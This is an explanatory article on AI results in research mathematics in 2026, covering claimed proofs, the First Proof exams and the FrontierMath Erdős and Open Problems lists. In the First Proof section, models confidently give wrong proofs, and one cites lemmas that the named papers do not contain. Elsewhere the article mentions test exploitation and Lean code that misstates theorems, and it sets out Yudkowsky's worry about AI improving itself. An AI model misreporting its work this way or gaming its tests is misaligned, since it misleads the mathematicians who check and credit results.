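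The code proves the Riemann hypothesis in full, but its result on the generalized Riemann hypothesis is slightly narrower than some headlines suggested. Some mathematicians use that name for a claim about much broader families of functions, while the code covers only Dirichlet L-functions. These are used to study how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, where each number is 4 more than the last.

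The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human being could claim to understand the document or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. The complaint about responsibility is serious, but the doubt about correctness looks weak. The association published the statement hours before the Lean and Mathlib communities announced their findings, and no one has full certainty about a long proof that humans wrote and refereed, either. Aaronson points out that mathematicians and companies had retracted several AI results without Lean certificates, but none with them.

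Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who compiled the code himself, called the result "an historic moment" (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked it as the least digested of three AI-assisted results he noted that day, another of which concerned the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Few mathematicians seem to dispute the importance of the Riemann result.

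### VP ≠ VNP

A result in theoretical computer science followed three days later. The field's best-known open question, P versus NP, is another Millennium Prize problem. It asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In 1979 Leslie Valiant posed an algebraic counterpart, in which the steps are additions and multiplications of ordinary numbers. He conjectured that the classes VP and VNP, which correspond roughly to P and NP, are different.

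For a two-by-two table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more products, but the determinant still adds some and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all.

Dropping the minus signs from the determinant gives the permanent, which is much harder to calculate. A method taught in first algebra courses finds the determinant of a 100 × 100 table in a few hundred thousand multiplications, but it depends on cancellations between positive and negative terms, which the permanent lacks. The best general methods known for the permanent would take more than 10^30 steps for a table of that size. If Valiant's conjecture is true, nobody will find a fast general method.

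On November 23 Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture, and OpenAI released another a few hours later. Both show that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, even for methods that store and reuse intermediate results. In August, OpenAI's model had proved a lower bound of about n⁴/log n, and only for formulas, which have to recompute an intermediate result each time they use it.

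The proof checker Lean verified both proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year." Quanta's reporter wrote that the theorem now interests mainly complexity theorists and that its consequences for P versus NP remain unclear.

Two companies reached the same 47-year-old target within hours of each other. That makes it less likely that success on this kind of problem depends on Alpöge or on one unreleased model, a possibility left open after the Riemann hypothesis. The near-tie doesn't settle how far people steered either system, since both companies employ strong mathematicians and both could have started from the same recent papers. The prompts would be better evidence about autonomy than the release times are.

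### Whether AI solved only the problems that suit it

Solving a famous problem can give a misleading picture of an AI system's ability if its failures go unreported. Suppose a system attempts 40 famous open problems and has a 5% chance of solving each, independently of the others. It has an 87% chance of solving at least one. Newspapers will report that success, and a reader who doesn't know about the other 39 attempts may conclude that the system can solve famous problems, even though it fails on average 19 times out of 20.

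The 5% need not be the same for every problem, which strengthens the objection. Some problems may have stayed open for reasons that pose little difficulty for AI, such as needing a tedious search or a combination of tools from fields whose experts rarely talk to one another. AI would solve these first, and because they are famous, people would overestimate how much of mathematics was within its reach.

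Counterexamples are the most obvious results to doubt as evidence of genuine research, because a system may find them by search. The Jacobian conjecture had stood since 1939 partly because mathematicians had spent so much effort trying to prove it, and a system that keeps trying candidates has an advantage when a conjecture is false. A single valid counterexample disproves the conjecture, whether or not the finder can explain why it works. This doubt applies less to the unit distance conjecture, because its disproof needed an infinite family of examples, which search may have suggested, and a general proof, which search couldn't have supplied.

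The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss. Checking zeros one at a time can never prove the hypothesis, so the proof had to be theoretical. People had also named the problem in advance, including Litt in the discussion of his bet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for many years that advanced AI could cause human extinction, accepts that one could "reasonably" have raised the selection objection against earlier results. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that it fails here because the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people most often named beforehand as a warning sign. He offers no count to support "most often," but he is right that naming a problem in advance weakens the objection. In the example of the 40 problems, the chance of solving one particular problem named in advance is only 5%, so solving it is much more surprising than solving at least one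 of the 40.

Naming a problem in advance prevents people from choosing it afterwards because AI solved it, but part of the objection still holds, because the problem may happen to suit AI. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology described the October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas," and Tao's first impression of the full proof was that it used the whole power of modern work in two large areas of mathematics. A model that has absorbed most of the literature should be unusually good at problems of this type. It may be much worse at problems that need theory that doesn't exist yet, and the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be a less clean test of this than many people had expected.

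VP ≠ VNP is slight evidence that AI's ability is broad, since it comes from another field and was also a long-standing target. P versus NP is evidence against this, because it remained open in early December even though Quanta Magazine says AI companies seem particularly keen to resolve it. Anthropic's disclosure of Claude's earlier failure on the Riemann hypothesis is valuable for the same reason. A defender of the selection objection would need to state, before the next results arrive, which features separate the famous problems AI can solve from those it can't. Showing that AI's ability is broad would require a record of every serious attempt, including the failures, with successes across different kinds of problem.

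### From famous problems to anything that can be tested

Yudkowsky says that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test," and he counts improving AI itself as one of those things. An AI that could do this might help build a better successor, which could then do the same, with possibly catastrophic results. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium is not immediately deadly, but the same production line might soon reach that level.

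The reasoning presumably starts from how the models are trained. A model makes many attempts at a task, a test picks out the successes, and training strengthens whatever led to them. The improved model then attempts something harder. Nothing in this process is specific to mathematics. If it took AI from school contests to the Riemann hypothesis in under two years, it might do something similar wherever a test can pick out successes.

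The natural reply is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Lean gives a definite verdict on each step, usually at little cost, and the verdict doesn't vary from one day to the next. The size of the Riemann proof shows how much this could matter. Imagine a system that proves each lemma correctly 99.99% of the time, with errors independent of one another. Without a checker, the chance that all 819,000 lemmas are right is about 3 in 10^36, which is zero for practical purposes. With a checker, the system finds each bad lemma at once and tries again, so the same modest error rate costs it only some extra computing. (Many of the lemmas may be unnecessary, but even 100,000 of them would leave a chance of only about 1 in 22,000.)

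Few other fields can check a result as quickly and reliably as a proof assistant checks a formal proof. A drug trial takes years, and chance affects the result. AI research is somewhere in between. Developers can measure whether a new training method makes a model better at predicting text or completing tasks, but a convincing experiment may require an expensive training run, and a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. A score can also go up because a model has learned to exploit the test, whereas a proof that the proof assistant's kernel accepts is valid.

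Yudkowsky's claim therefore depends largely on what he means by "definitely". If he means tests as exact and easy to run as Lean's, the claim is plausible but covers only part of AI research. Some programming tasks qualify, such as making code run faster without changing its output. If he means anything with a measurable score, the claim certainly covers AI research, but a success that depended on perfect checking is weaker evidence about that research.

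The reply also has a gap, because Lean can check a step but can't show which steps are worth taking. Nobody could directly test the plan to use √X theta lifts. Its value became clear only when the proof came together, after much other work. Choosing well under that kind of uncertainty is a large part of research in every field, and a model that can do it in number theory might be able to do it elsewhere. How reassuring or alarming this is depends again on Alpöge's role, since he picked the direction before Claude began to surprise him.

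Yudkowsky's side would have a much stronger case if essentially the same system achieved something comparable in a field where tests are slow or noisy, and if somebody had named the target beforehand. The best evidence for his main worry would be a training method that AI designed with little human steering, that beats the best human-designed method on the same budget, and that keeps its advantage on larger models and on tasks not used to develop it.

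Those who think mathematics is special would need to show that AI's ability falls sharply when the checking gets worse. They could test this within mathematics by giving two identical copies of a model the same unsolved problems and computing budget, but letting only one use the proof checker Lean throughout. Specialists would then grade the proofs without knowing which copy wrote them. If the copy without Lean did far worse, much of the success of 2026 would be due to the checker, and one should be cautious about expecting similar results in fields that have nothing like it. If it did nearly as well, the reply to Yudkowsky would be much weaker.

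## Exams built from unpublished research problems

A group of mathematicians launched the exam First Proof in February 2026. It has a fixed list of problems and counts every failure, unlike milestones based on famous problems. Its problems are much more modest than the famous ones. Mathematicians encounter them in their own research, solve them, and keep the proofs private until the AI systems have answered. This rules out the simplest form of contamination, in which a model has memorized the proof.

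*First Proof* (2026), the paper that introduced the project, restricts the exam to "the final and most well-specified stage of math research." By that stage, someone has chosen the question and the concepts, and only the proof is missing.

### The first batch

The organizers published ten problems with encrypted answers, so that they could later show they already had the proofs, and gave everyone a week to try the problems. No human proof was longer than five pages. Participants ran their own AI systems, nobody verified how much humans had helped, and nobody formally graded the answers. The organizers said the list was not yet a benchmark.

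In earlier tests of public models, GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable. Harvard FAS reports that the companies and the public together solved six or more during the week, and that some answers were almost impossible to vet.

OpenAI attempted all ten problems. After hearing from outside experts, it thought at least five of its proofs were probably correct and accepted that another, which it had been confident about, was wrong (Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*). For some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts, and OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* concedes that the process was "not as clean as we would like." Picking the best attempt is mathematical help if the person picking can tell a good proof from a bad one. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one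 of the organizers, raised this difficulty with Scientific American, asking, once people are involved, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

### The second batch

For the second batch, in June, the organizers answered Williams's question by running every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Contributors supplied proofs of at most eight pages and wrote down in advance how new and how hard they thought each one was. They agreed not to work for AI companies during the project and not to discuss the problems with any AI system unless the provider had agreed to keep no data. The organizers tried the candidate problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because an AI search found a reference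 that nearly settled it. The models solved none of the remaining ten.

Each system then received all ten problems at once, on a rented computer that First Proof controlled, and had 24 hours to answer without further contact. Only public models could take part, either alone or inside a harness, which is software that calls a model many times and has it check its own work. Two or three specialists refereed each answer without knowing which system had written it. The top two of the four grades, "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions," counted as a pass. A gap called for minor rather than major revisions if the referee would trust a competent specialist to fix it and would not need to check the repair. A correct proof could not fail because of clumsy writing or poor citations.

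Nature called this the first test to combine research-level problems, questions absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Between them, the systems passed on seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University that relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, passed on six and cost $3,186. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, with a single prompt per problem, passed on five for $117. A UCLA harness built on the same model also passed on five but cost $4,799. Momus, a Princeton harness that used a Google model, passed on one for about $1,014, but timeouts partly corrupted its run.

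*ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that repeated timeouts at OpenAI's end left the system with no answer to Problem 6. Its base model solved that problem alone, and the organizers found it plausible that ProofCouncil would have too. The harness therefore added one problem to the base model's total, or perhaps two without the timeouts, at 27 times the price. UCLA's harness passed on the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, at 41 times the price.

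The time people spent on a problem was a poor guide to how hard it was for the AI systems. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four to five months of serious effort into the work behind Problem 6, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on Problem 4. Running the four systems on that problem cost nearly $1,250, and none made substantial progress.

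### One problem and four answers

Problem 3, from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov of ETH Zürich, takes little background to state. A gambler splits $1 among several independent bets in any proportions. Each bet returns its stake with probability p and otherwise returns nothing, so the average return is p dollars. If the gambler puts the whole dollar on one bet, the chance of getting back at least the average is exactly p. The task is to find the values of p for which no other split gives a lower chance.

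Some values of p are easy to rule out. If p is between 1/2 and 1, two equal bets reach the average only if both win, which has probability p², less than p. If p is between 1/3 and 1/2, three equal bets reach the average only if at least two win. At p = 0.4, the chance of that is 35.2%, below the required 40%.

Other values always work, including p = 1/k for any whole number k. To see why, suppose each bet is painted one of k colors at random and the red bets win. The stakes total $1, so at least one color must hold $1/k or more. The colors are interchangeable, so red has at least a 1/k chance of being such a color.

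Letting j of n colors win covers p = j/n, but requires knowing how many groups of j colors hold at least the average. This is a form of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old. The conjecture is that if n numbers sum to at least zero, and n is at least 4j, then at least a fraction j/n of the groups of j numbers also sum to at least zero. Spotting this link was the contributors' main idea. The conjecture is only partly proved, and the part they could use settles every p up to 10^−46, so the exam question had no complete known answer. The inequality may hold all the way to 1/3, but the contributors suspect that proving this would be about as hard as proving the conjecture.

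ProofCouncil gave the counterexamples, proved the case p = 1/k, and added the family p = 2/k for k ≥ 6 (for example, p = 2/7), which the referees thought was new. It missed the link to the conjecture, so it also missed the result for tiny p, and it left out some citations. All three referees asked for minor revisions, so it passed.

The referees rejected the attempts by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, UCLA's harness and Momus. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a proof for every p up to 1/3. The proof relied on two lemmas that the model attributed to published papers, but the papers did not contain them. Even a slightly weaker form of one lemma would imply another open conjecture. UCLA's harness relied on a similar pair of lemmas, and the referees built an explicit counterexample to one of them. Momus proved only the case p = 1/k, using a published argument that it did not cite, and wrongly conjectured that the only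 other value that works is zero.

A grader with only an answer key might have ranked ChatGPT's answer first, because it covered the whole range in which the inequality might hold. Finding the gap took specialists who looked up the cited papers. Abouzaid and colleagues often saw such gaps, in answers that treated routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones. ProofCouncil passed with mathematics that was correct and partly new, but it did not find the idea that the contributors considered the point of the problem.

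### The third batch

The third batch followed in October and tested five systems on questions with human proofs of up to 12 pages, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). Each system again had 24 hours and one attempt per question. About 30 reviewers graded the answers double-blind, this time scoring correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work separately.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that correctness was scored from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 or better counted as correct. Submitting no answer scored zero. If a sound proof earns 1 and a worthless one loses 1, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when the system is more likely right than wrong.

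| System | Main models | Correct answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra | itself, from a single prompt | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 | not stated |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10, with 5 not attempted | not stated |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 |

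The costs come from the press release by First Proof (2026), which gives them for three systems. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil failed only on the problem about geodesic boundaries, which GPT-6 Astra solved on its own. A harness can also make results worse, since MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than that model did from one prompt.

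Siege, which Anthropic provided, was the system that used the option not to answer. It got three of its five submissions right, a slightly lower share than GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten. A mathematician who has to check every answer might well prefer a cautious system if the answers it does give are more reliable.

Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Every one of its answers contained major errors, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concluded that open models trail closed ones in research mathematics by much more than the four months or so that Epoch AI had measured on general benchmarks, but one model in one harness is weak evidence for that. The top three entrants, ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and MerLean, were also the only ones with web search, so access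 to the literature may explain part of the gap.

Scholarship improved more slowly than correctness. In June, referees flagged missing or wrong references in six of ProofCouncil's nine answers. In October, they found the citations adequate in seven of its ten answers, but in only four of GPT-6 Astra's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition. Poor citation also raises the question of who deserves credit for the ideas. The most visible case was in June, when answers to Problem 2 took an argument from a published paper and reused its labels, but didn't cite the paper for that argument.

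### What a score can show

An unpublished proof may closely resemble a published one. Richard Schwartz of Brown University based Problem 2 on his own published theorem about paper Möbius bands, changing the setting so that nobody could quote the theorem directly. Three systems passed, all by adapting his proof to the new setting. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could do this fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might work for years. Recognizing and adapting the right argument is a research skill, but a lesser one than inventing the argument. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5, on random processes, is better evidence of invention. It used a different approach from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

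The choice of problems made the exam easier in some ways and harder in others. People selected the questions, knew that each had an answer they could grade, and capped the length of the human proofs. A researcher starting on a new question has none of these assurances and may spend months on something false or out of reach. Four of the ten June problems even stated the correct answer and asked only for a proof. On Problems 1 and 8, which left the answer open, Momus set out to prove the opposite of the truth. On the other hand, the ten June problems were all ones that several public models had failed to solve in trial runs, which made the exam harder than an unfiltered sample of short research questions.

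For these reasons, a score of 9 out of 10 is weak evidence of how often an AI would succeed on problems that nobody has solved. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks in general. It treats a benchmark result as a different kind of achievement from an open research claim, not a lesser degree of the same kind.

Ten problems is also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from a larger pool, ProofCouncil's score of 9 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 7 with one from about 35% to 93%. The two systems' results differed on only four problems, and ProofCouncil did better on three of them. Four tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven 62.5% of the time.

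Pooling the batches would give a larger sample, but it would be hard to interpret because the problems, the length cap, the grading scale and the systems all changed between June and October. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than before. ProofCouncil went from six to nine, so this figure seems to credit it with a seventh problem in June, the one it lost to timeouts. A gain of two could easily be luck, because a system with a constant 60% chance of solving each problem would get scores that differ by at least two on two such exams about half the time.

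Old exams are also poor tests of later systems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues ran their harness, Ansatz, on the June problems in September and counted all ten as passes, including one partial result. The answers had been public for three months. The team switched off web search so the system could not look them up, but that would not remove anything its model had learned in training. A language model also checked the solutions, and the team's own experiments show that such checks can be unreliable. When the AI workers reviewed their own results, they rejected 3 of 831. A fresh AI reviewer then rejected 20 of 206 that the team selected from those the workers had accepted.

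### The organizers' replies and the next batch

The organizers concede that writing problems of this kind takes substantial human effort, which limits how many they can offer, and that grading ten of them takes about 30 specialists. They also say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions, which they consider at least as important as proofs. To address doubts about trust, they publish the problems, both sets of solutions, the referee reports, the logs and the code. First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it tests, but in the second batch it did not use the donations to pay its editors or directors.

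First Proof requires public models, so its rules would have excluded the internal version of Astra that produced OpenAI's ten results of August. It therefore measures what mathematicians can use, and its results may lag behind what the companies' internal models can do.

The organizers will run the fourth batch in the first half of January 2027, testing open-weight and closed systems separately to study how the open ones fail. The larger difficulty for the closed systems is that the exam has little room left to measure improvement. One system has scored 9 of 10, and every October problem was solved by at least one system, so the exam is close to the ceiling that the Olympiad has already reached. Harder problems would make scores even less comparable between batches. Entering October's ProofCouncil again, unchanged, would help with the comparison. A drop in its score would suggest that the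 problems had become harder, and newer systems could be compared with it on the same ten questions.

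## Success rates on fixed lists of open problems

First Proof's contributors already had proofs of their problems, but other testers give AI systems a list of problems that nobody has solved and count how many the systems settle. This yields a success rate, which a test on one famous theorem cannot. The overall rates published in 2026 mostly range from 0% to about 9%, but the tests used different lists, budgets and definitions of "solved".

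### Five gaps in announced successes

Much of the evidence about AI in research mathematics consists of successes that companies chose to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, take four objections to such evidence from a lecture by Tao and add a fifth of their own:

- Unreported failures: "successes are announced and failures are not," as Tao puts it, so readers see how many problems AI solved but not how many it tried.
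- Undisclosed cost: companies often omit the number of attempts and the computing power.
- Unclear human help: the users may be expert mathematicians, and without their prompts nobody can tell how far they steered the search.
- Unclear contamination: some or all of the solution may already be in print. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president credited GPT-5 with solving ten Erdős problems whose solutions it had in fact found in the literature, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.
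- No comparison across models: different models rarely attempt the same problems, so nobody knows which is best or when AI first became able to solve them.

A fixed list closes four of these gaps, provided the testers choose the problems before the run, give every model the same budget and no advice, and report every result. Contamination needs a different remedy, because no test procedure can change what a model was trained on. Using problems that are still open rules out the worst case, a complete solution in the training data, but the main ideas may already be published. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solvable with a small change to a known method.

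### FrontierMath Erdős

Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, runs the website that catalogs Erdős's problems, and he used to criticize people who treated it as a benchmark. Many of the problems AI solved there were obscure, and their solutions were simple variations on well-known techniques. For FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, he went through the 652 problems still open in August 2026 and picked those that seemed most interesting and difficult. A solution to any of them had to be worthy of a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it.

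His choices became 68 conjectures covering 65 problems. They reflect his own tastes as well as Erdős's. For example, seven concern Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom roughly estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.

A model must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. It receives the formal statement, so it cannot choose a wording that makes the problem easy. Fifty of the 68 statements come from Formal Conjectures, an open-source library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI used AI to formalize the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. A program called Comparator checks that the submission proves exactly the given statement, without redefining any of its terms or assuming anything beyond Lean's standard axioms. This prevents mismatches like those Xena found between OpenAI's papers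 and their Lean code.

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It can use programming tools, a computer algebra system and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but has no internet access. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 settled none.

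That score does not include Astra's most historic solution, which was to Problem 1. The problem dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property, but the second has a smaller maximum. Repeated doubling gives a set of n numbers whose largest is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had reduced that fraction from a half to about 0.22, and Erdős conjectured that it could not get arbitrarily close to zero.

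Astra's disproof showed that for any fraction, however small, some set of this kind has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ. But the testers had calculated the model's costs using another model's prices, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, which brought the cost of the disproof to $405, so it did not count.

#### What the 3% means

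Epoch AI made extra attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and varying the harness. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra settled five conjectures.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets with distinct totals | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Coloring infinite networks | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
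| 126 | Prime factors of sums | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Networks that avoid a pattern | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none of them.

Astra's chance of success therefore varies from problem to problem. If it were 3% on every problem, six successes in six attempts on problem 74 would be roughly a one-in-a-billion event. Astra seems to settle two of the conjectures almost every time and three some of the time, but it may be unable to settle dozens of others at these budgets. The repeats also make it unlikely that Astra beat the other four models by luck. All ten of its successes on problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and every other model failed on both.

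Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, which is $300 divided by 3%. That is a fair average for the benchmark run but would be a poor guide to the cost of solving more of the list, because many more attempts at the same budget might solve nothing new. The full set of attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures settled.

The requirement to use Lean probably lowers the scores. A model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while formalizing it, especially if the argument uses a theorem that Lean's library lacks. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous unsolved one,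 though mathematicians would often consider that the definitive result on the conjecture.

#### Progress since September

By October 29, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%), according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were in OpenAI's October release. The 25% isn't comparable with Astra's 3% because it combines everybody's solutions, whatever they cost.

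None of the models Epoch AI had tested by that date could have learned these solutions in training, since the latest published cutoff for their training data was in June. Future models' training data may include them. Epoch AI can then drop the solved conjectures and compare all models on the rest. The remaining conjectures will probably be harder, so scores could fall even as models improve. The comparison will be fair only if Epoch AI recalculates the older models' scores on the shorter list.

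### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's other list of unsolved problems doesn't use Lean. FrontierMath: Open Problems began with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July 2026. The mathematicians who contribute them say in advance how much a solution would matter. The launch post, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, gives an example of each of the four grades:

- Moderately interesting: build networks that improve a lower limit on certain Ramsey numbers.
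- Solid result: construct a family of surfaces of a certain type with as many singular points as one likes.
- Major advance: find a degree-23 polynomial with whole-number coefficients whose roots have the symmetries of a group called M₂₃.
- Breakthrough: find an algorithm that decides whether one can untie a knot by letting the string pass through itself exactly once.

A success rate usually doesn't show how significant the solutions are. Ten moderately interesting solutions and ten breakthroughs would give the same percentage, but the grades let readers see the difference.

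A computer program checks the answers, so each problem must ask for something that is hard to find but easy to test. For example, a Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a 668 × 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A program can check one by comparing just 222,778 pairs of rows, but nobody had built one. For problems that ask for a construction of every size, the program tests the proposed method on a few large cases. Passing these tests is strong evidence that the method works for every size, but it isn't proof.

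This format excludes most research mathematics, because most open problems ask for the proof of a general statement. Failure can also be hard to interpret, because a problem may have no solution of the required kind. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an Epoch AI estimate that this is true of 10% to 40% of the problems, so even a perfect mathematician might score only 60%.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says the list provides "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics. Epoch AI runs each model four times on each problem and adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it. But anyone else may try the problems too, with any budget and any amount of help. The list won't produce scores for comparing models, as the launch post acknowledges. It can show only whether AI has solved problems of a given grade.

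#### Which problems have fallen

The first FrontierMath problem that AI solved was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 but failed to prove. Brian had graded it moderately interesting and, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, planned to write up the solution for publication. In late July, David Turturean, working mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro, solved a problem from the next grade up. It concerns the symmetries of equations over the 2-adic numbers, a number system built on powers of 2.

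Two better-known problems were solved by mid-August. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026) credits the M₂₃ problem to humans, because one of the solvers said the human and AI reasoning probably couldn't be sharply separated. It provisionally credits the Hadamard matrix problem to AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude.

Until September, Epoch AI counted any solution that AI had not reached autonomously as human. It then added the label "human + AI" for solutions in which AI was instrumental but people directed it, and it suggests treating these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. This is sensible for measuring how useful AI is to mathematicians but too generous for measuring autonomy, and the change alone can raise AI's success rate.

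The list of problems has changed too. Epoch AI removed Brian's conjecture in July, after AI had solved it, because it decided the problem fell short of the minimum standard for notability. It also removed the knot problem, its own example of a breakthrough, because the checking program might not recognize a correct solution. Both decisions had good reasons, but removing problems after they are solved can distort a success rate. If AI had solved two problems out of 20, dropping one of them would cut its rate from 10% to about 5%. A reader can get a stable rate by using the list as it stood on a stated date and keeping every problem, including those that later looked too minor.

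### Two mass runs

Google DeepMind also ran its agent Aletheia on a much larger list, the 700 problems then marked as open on Bloom's site. Aletheia answered 13 correctly, but nine of those answers were already in the literature, which leaves four new solutions, or 0.6% of the list. Feng and colleagues consider the novelty negligible for three of these and minor for the fourth, problem 1051. If a solution needed at least minor novelty to count, the success rate would be 1 in 700, or 0.14%.

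OpenAI said it had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The 722 papers in its October release covered 372 of them, a rate of 9.3% including partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the roughly 4,000 problems, and about 100 special cases. Fewer than 40 results were of other kinds.

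Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so the model was not simply picking off false conjectures by finding exceptions.

#### How many results have Lean proofs

Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, while about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's November post. The first figure seems to be a share of the 372 problems and the second is a share of the 722 papers, so they needn't match. The first also counts only complete proofs, which may exclude some Lean files.

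Both figures overstate how many main theorems Lean has confirmed. Xena found that in about 38 of 290 cases (13%), the code did not state the main theorem. If the same rate applies throughout, Lean has confirmed roughly 37% to 39% of the main theorems. The remaining results may well be correct, but somebody still has to check them another way.

#### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues add that 14 more papers had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

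Those 17 papers are only 2.4% of the release, but that was the count after four days, far too little time for experts to read all 722 papers. The final number is also hard to predict because some papers depend on others. For example, one paper's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions uses two other new results from the release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

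#### What OpenAI disclosed

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI says most results came from one prompt to one agent. That would mean there was little human steering after the start, but a prompt can itself suggest an approach. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so for the great majority, readers have to trust the company about how much human guidance the model received.

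The company also said that each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, all 4,000 would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. Adamczewski and Bloom's $10,000 falls within that range. But failed attempts may have run longer, and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the most celebrated result in the release, did not come from the standard procedure.

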